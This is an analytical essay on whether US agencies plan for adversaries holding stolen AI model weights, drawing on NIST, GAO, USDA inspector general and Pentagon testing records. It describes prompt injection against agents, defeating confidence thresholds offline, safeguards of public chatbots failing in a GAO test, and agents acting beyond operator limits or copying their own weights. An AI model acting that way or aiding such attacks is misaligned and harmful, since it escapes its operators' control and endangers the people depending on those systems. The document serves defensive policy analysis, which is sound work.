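Least privilege means giving each user or program only the access it needs. Megas and colleagues apply this principle to AI agents and add that organisations should usually restrict or forbid an agent's ability to run arbitrary code. An attacker who takes control of an agent through prompt injection can then misuse only the tools the agent has. Knowing the model's weights may make it easier to take control, but it doesn't give the agent new permissions.

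Other safeguards depend more on the attacker's knowledge than they seem to. For AI used in cyber defence, Megas and colleagues suggest confidence thresholds, which let a system act on a model's answer only when its confidence score is high enough. Thresholds can catch ordinary errors, but an attacker with the weights can search for an input that produces a wrong answer with high confidence, and can test offline whether it clears a likely threshold. A human reviewer is a better safeguard against this attacker, provided the reviewer looks at evidence beyond the model's answer.

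Human review also has limits. In NIST's résumé example, recruiters interview the people the model selects, so they may notice an applicant who is less skilled than their résumé suggested. But they may never see the good applicants whom the doctored résumés pushed out. Checking a random sample of rejected applications would reveal some of these errors, and would work equally well whether or not the attacker had the model's weights.

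### Agents that act without instructions

The October 2026 key practices address a different danger from the 2024 guidance, although the NSA and CISA helped write both. NIST and its partners define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that break the limits set by its operator. They treat an action as instructed if an adversary caused it, and give prompt injection and a deliberately planted backdoor as examples. If a thief used stolen weights to write a prompt injection and an agent obeyed it, the key practices wouldn't count the attack as the main cause of a control incident, and it would be a matter for ordinary cybersecurity instead.

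In the key practices, the agencies advise organisations to find and restrict "channels for creating copies of SI model weights", along with ways of running a model unmonitored. The concern in this document is mainly that an agent might copy the weights itself, but the restrictions may also prevent some thefts by humans who try to use those channels.

Several other practices would help a deployer whose model's weights have leaked. The agencies recommend limiting an agent's access to what its task requires, allowing it to contact only approved parts of the network, and making it quick to stop. These measures restrict the agent whether it misbehaves on its own or follows an attacker's hidden instructions. The agencies also want organisations to run drills for control incidents, and a deployer could easily add one in which an outsider has the weights.

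The agencies also tell organisations to design security controls on the expectation that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". This worst-case assumption is about the agent's skill, not an outsider's knowledge of the model, but it shows that official guidance can state a pessimistic assumption in one sentence and leave organisations to work out the details. The 2024 guidance has no equivalent sentence telling deployers to expect an attacker with stolen model weights.

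## What records of government practice show

Official guidance leaves deployers to decide whether to assume that an attacker has their model's weights. Only records of what agencies do can show whether any of them make that assumption, and the public records are indirect evidence at best. The most informative record comes from a May 2026 inspection of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA). Inspectors found that the department had put most of its AI systems into use without the security approval its own rules require.

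### What would count as planning

Any of these records would be good evidence that an agency plans for a weight-holding adversary:

- a threat model for a particular system that states what the attacker knows
- a test report showing that the testers had the deployed weights
- a contract that requires such tests, or requires the supplier to tell the agency about a theft
- a plan for replacing the model, or working without it, if someone steals the weights

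For the benefits office, the first could be one sentence: the attacker has the current weights but not the system prompt, and can submit claims through the public website. An auditor could then check whether the testers had the same access. A plan for ordinary breakdowns would be weaker evidence, because a theft of the weights might not trigger it.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, lists the 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy as a reference in a short paper on malicious use of generative AI, but the citation doesn't show that any agency has used the taxonomy.

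### Missing security approvals at the Department of Agriculture

Most US federal departments have an inspector general, an internal watchdog that audits them and reports to Congress. The Department of Agriculture inspector general's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026) covers all 82 AI uses that the department listed as operational in its 2024 inventory. From July 2025 to March 2026, the inspectors interviewed officials and compared the department's records with federal requirements.

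USDA rules require every IT system to have an authorisation to operate, which is a senior official's formal decision to accept the risk of running it. The inspectors found that 73 of the 82 AI uses had started without one and did not appear in the department's security tracking tool. Two of the other nine lacked required documents in the tool, so only seven, or about 9% of the 82, had both the authorisation and the documents.

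An official deciding whether to authorise a system reviews its risks, so that review would be a natural time to record what an attacker might know. A team that skipped authorisation could still have written a threat model or obtained one from its supplier. But officials told the inspectors that they had not updated or developed any policies or procedures for AI, so it seems unlikely that the department regularly recorded what attackers might know, even if a few careful teams did.

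USDA OIG also picked eight AI uses whose descriptions suggested that people's rights, safety or access to services might depend on the output. It found that the chief information officer's staff had not carried out or documented the required reviews of whether these uses were high-impact. The sample wasn't random, so it can't be used to estimate a rate for all 82. But the finding suggests that the department hadn't worked out how much harm a successful attack could do. Without knowing that, it would struggle to judge whether precautions against stolen weights were justified.

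Even the figure of 82 is uncertain. The department compiles its inventory by asking staff once a year to report their own AI uses, and the inspectors could not verify that the list was complete. The department may therefore run models it doesn't know about, and it can't find out who has copies of those.

An AI use can be anything from a tool that drafts text to a model that helps decide who receives a payment, so a thief may not want to attack all 73 of the USDA systems. The inspectors checked compliance with federal standards, not resistance to particular attacks, so a system could pass with no plan for stolen weights. They write that cybersecurity controls protect models "from unauthorized access or tampering", but they don't discuss what an attacker would know after getting a copy.

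The department agreed with all four recommendations. It promised that by 31 December 2026 it would have a process for reviewing authorisations when staff add AI to a system, with a risk assessment "where needed". It was also exploring a contract for outside testing of AI products, which could require the supplier to give testers the deployed weights.

Auditors have found weak oversight of AI elsewhere. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported in December 2025 that the Energy Department's inspector general had found no department-wide framework for governing AI and cybersecurity. In an earlier audit of 23 agencies, GAO found that 10 had met all the AI requirements that applied to them, such as preparing an inventory, 12 had met only some, and one was exempt. Agencies have had more AI to track since then, as their reported use more than doubled from 2023 to 2024, according to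 GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026).

### GAO's work on AI threats

GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), released on 20 November, is mainly about attackers who use AI and defenders who use it against them. GAO reviewed research and agency documents, interviewed officials and specialists, and held a multi-day expert meeting. It asked how AI has strengthened attackers, how it helps defenders and causes them difficulties, and what policymakers could do. None of these questions is specifically about attacks on the models that agencies run. The closest GAO's summary comes to that subject is a warning that generative AI brings new risks that can "expand the attack surface", meaning the parts of a system that an attacker can reach.

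One of GAO's examples is still relevant to attackers' knowledge. In a June 2026 case, attackers used a team of AI agents to develop malware that security products would miss. The agents looked for new techniques in published security research, tried them against different products in test environments and reported the results. GAO treats this as an attack that uses AI, but it also resembles the offline preparation in ATLAS. GAO's summary doesn't mention stolen weights, and the attackers may not have needed any.

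GAO lists 16 policy options, and a few would limit the harm from an adversary who has a model's weights. One is human approval for important actions that an AI system proposes. Another is a fallback for critical security work, such as rule-based software or a manual procedure, which is close to a plan for working without a compromised model. But GAO describes the fallback as being for when an AI system fails, becomes unavailable or produces results inconsistent with its purpose. A theft of weights causes none of these at first, so an agency that adopted the option would need to add theft as a reason to switch to the fallback. GAO offers these options for policymakers to consider, so the list isn't evidence that agencies have adopted them.

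Two days earlier, GAO had released *Artificial Intelligence*, which describes a covert test in which investigators used common AI platforms to create viable attack plans. *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) names the platforms as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and reports that their safeguards failed to stop the investigators.

In this published government test, people tried to defeat the safeguards of public AI products, not agency systems. GAO examined whether a user could get dangerous help from a model, whereas the benefits office needs to know whether a claimant could make its model approve a false claim. The result still supports fixing the weaknesses ordinary users can exploit first, and then paying for a test with the weights.

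### How the Pentagon tests weapons

In the Defense Department (also called the Department of War since September 2025), the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees realistic tests of major weapons and other military systems. According to its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), DOT&E was overseeing 173 systems at the end of September 2025. During the year, it approved 87 test plans and published 28 evaluations of individual systems.

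DOT&E judged whether 12 systems could survive attack. Six could, two partly could and four could not, mainly because of vulnerabilities to cyberattack. Over the previous nine years it had rated 40 of 132 systems (30%) survivable. The systems it oversees range from trucks and missiles to payroll software, so these figures are weak evidence about AI models. They do show that the department can publish totals for a sensitive kind of test without revealing the details.

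Two of the test limitations that DOT&E reports would matter for a test of an AI system. In some tests, networks or parts of the system were off-limits to the cyber testers. If a model were stored there, the testers couldn't find out whether an intruder could copy its weights. In other tests, the tested system differed from the one that troops received. Similarly, if testers attack one version of a model and the department then deploys another, the result may not hold for the new weights.

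Pentagon testers already imitate particular enemies, using stand-ins called threat surrogates. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of the same report, describes the surrogates they need. The Navy, for example, needs a moving target that can represent a diesel-electric submarine and a supersonic target that can copy the steep dives of some anti-ship missiles. A tester who has the deployed weights would be a similar stand-in for an enemy who has stolen a model file or recovered one from a captured drone. DOT&E doesn't list such a tester among its needs.

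It does call for more cyber red teams, for staff who can measure the performance and risk of systems that use AI, and for cyber testers to know more about AI-based methods of attack and defence. A white-box test of a model would need some of the same people, but having such staff doesn't mean they will run one.

A shortage of staff and methods may be part of the reason. The Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering describes the methods and tools for assessing AI systems as "still emerging". *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (Bertuca, January 2025) reported that the Pentagon's testers lacked the facilities, tools and expertise to evaluate major weapons against new technologies such as AI. Staff cuts have since limited DOT&E's capacity to oversee testing across its 173 programmes, according to a GAO finding reported by Legis1, a site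 that follows Congress.

In February 2025, the department's research and engineering office issued a guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems during development. DOT&E reported in its fiscal year 2024 summary that it had dealt with all comments on a manual for operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. These documents are evidence of what the department wants testers to do, but only reports from individual tests could show what they did.

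DOT&E also completed "Testing for Artificial Intelligence System Survivability", a report for the Senate Armed Services Committee, during fiscal year 2025. Judging by its title, this is the Pentagon document most likely to deal with attacks on AI models. The executive summary of the annual report gives only this report's title and status, so it doesn't show whether DOT&E considered an enemy who has the model's weights.

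### Maven and other classified evaluations

Planning against stolen weights would be easy to justify for Maven, a military system that uses computer vision to detect, label and track objects or people in images from aircraft and satellites. An enemy with the weights could test camouflage patterns on a copy of the model until one evaded detection, then paint it on real vehicles. In December 2022, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) took over the part of Maven that analyses imagery.

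The inspectors general of the Defense Department and NGA issued their *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Integration of Maven* on 10 February 2026. The full report is classified, and the Defense Department's inspector general says no redacted version is available. The report's public entry lists one recommendation, with its text withheld.

NGA OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) includes an unclassified summary of a review of how effectively NGA had brought Maven into its work and supplied it to the armed forces. The inspectors found significant progress but no formal process for prioritising and standardising Maven's AI capabilities and their upkeep. They recommended a documented process with milestones and a plan for maintaining those capabilities.

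Such a plan could sensibly set out how NGA would replace a stolen model. The summary doesn't mention theft or any attack on the models. This is weak evidence about Maven's security, because the inspectors were asking about something else and left most of their findings out of the public version.

Secrecy also limits what outsiders can learn from the follow-up. In a June 2026 memorandum, the Pentagon's inspector general announced a check on unfinished recommendations from five earlier reports (DoW OIG, *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations*, 2026). Two of the reports are about quantum technologies. The other three are about AI, and two of those are classified, including the one on Maven.

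Congress also hears some of the evidence in private. Before the public part of a U.S. Senate hearing on AI in cyber operations, senators met in closed session with experts from Cyber Command, the research agency DARPA and the Pentagon's AI office. Details of attacks on military models would be more likely to come up there than in public.

The Pentagon's auditors have sometimes published weaknesses after removing sensitive details. Inside Cybersecurity's *Pentagon watchdog finds military's AI data and technologies at risk* describes a partly redacted audit, apparently from 2020. The auditors found that military organisations and contractors weren't doing enough to keep unauthorised people out of the networks that supported AI projects. This is evidence that someone could have stolen model weights at the time, but not that anyone did. MeriTalk reports that, in a more recent audit, the inspector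 general found security controls missing on the links between Advana, a Pentagon data platform, and the systems that supply its data. Both findings concern conventional IT security, which auditors have long experience of checking.

### When the supplier has the weights

An agency that rents a model through an API needs the supplier's consent for a white-box test, and the supplier might refuse to hand over the weights because it would have to protect another copy. The agency may also never learn that someone has copied the weights from the supplier's servers, because its service continues as before and nothing unusual appears in its own logs. A contract that requires notice only when a breach affects the agency's data might not help, because the weights belong to the supplier and the thief may not have touched any agency records.

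Two additions to the contract would deal with most of this. The supplier could agree to arrange tests by people who have the weights of the version the agency uses, and to share the results. It could also agree to report any theft of those weights within a fixed time, even if the thief took no customer data. Agencies that rent the same version could share one test, although each would still have to test its own prompts, filters and connections to other software.

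An agency can ask for these terms when a system comes up for security approval. USDA's authorisation rules cover systems that contractors provide, including cloud services, so an official could refuse to approve a rented model until the supplier agrees to the terms. The official can't do this if the system goes into operation without coming up for approval, as most of USDA's AI uses did.

Suppliers also differ, and GAO found that agencies have used a range of approaches to acquire AI. An agency that has not done a white-box test deserves more criticism if it has the model's weights than if it has no right to see them.

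### What public silence can show

How much to infer from the absence of a public plan depends on how likely an agency with such a plan would be to reveal it. Let q be the probability, before looking at public records, that an agency plans for stolen weights. Let s be the chance that an agency with such a plan leaves some public evidence of it. If agencies without a plan never leave such evidence, the probability that an agency has a plan after a search finds nothing is

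q(1 − s) / (1 − qs)

Suppose q is 50%. For a military system with an s of 5%, finding nothing lowers the probability only to about 49%. For a civilian agency that publishes much more, s might be 60%, and finding nothing would lower the probability to about 29%. These values of s are guesses, but they show why finding nothing for Maven should change a reader's mind much less than finding nothing for a benefits system.

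Each additional silent agency adds less evidence if the agencies are silent for the same reason. If one classification rule keeps 20 military systems out of public reports, their absence is mostly evidence of the rule. Agencies also have reasons to hide both good and bad results. Publishing a failed white-box test would help attackers, and admitting that nobody had run one might encourage them.

The USDA inspection is much stronger evidence than a lack of publications because the inspectors could see internal records. They found that authorisations, documents and policies were missing. The inspection covers only one civilian department, though, which may have improved since March 2026. A department that runs weapons or intelligence systems might be far more careful, or might have similar gaps that outsiders can't see.

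Inspectors general could find out much more without revealing how any system defends itself. They could count how many threat models specify what the attacker knows, how many test teams had the deployed weights and how many contracts require notice of a theft. USDA OIG has published such counts for security approvals, and DOT&E publishes them for survivability. The Pentagon's inspector general could report, for example, that testers had the weights for four of 30 AI systems, without naming the systems.
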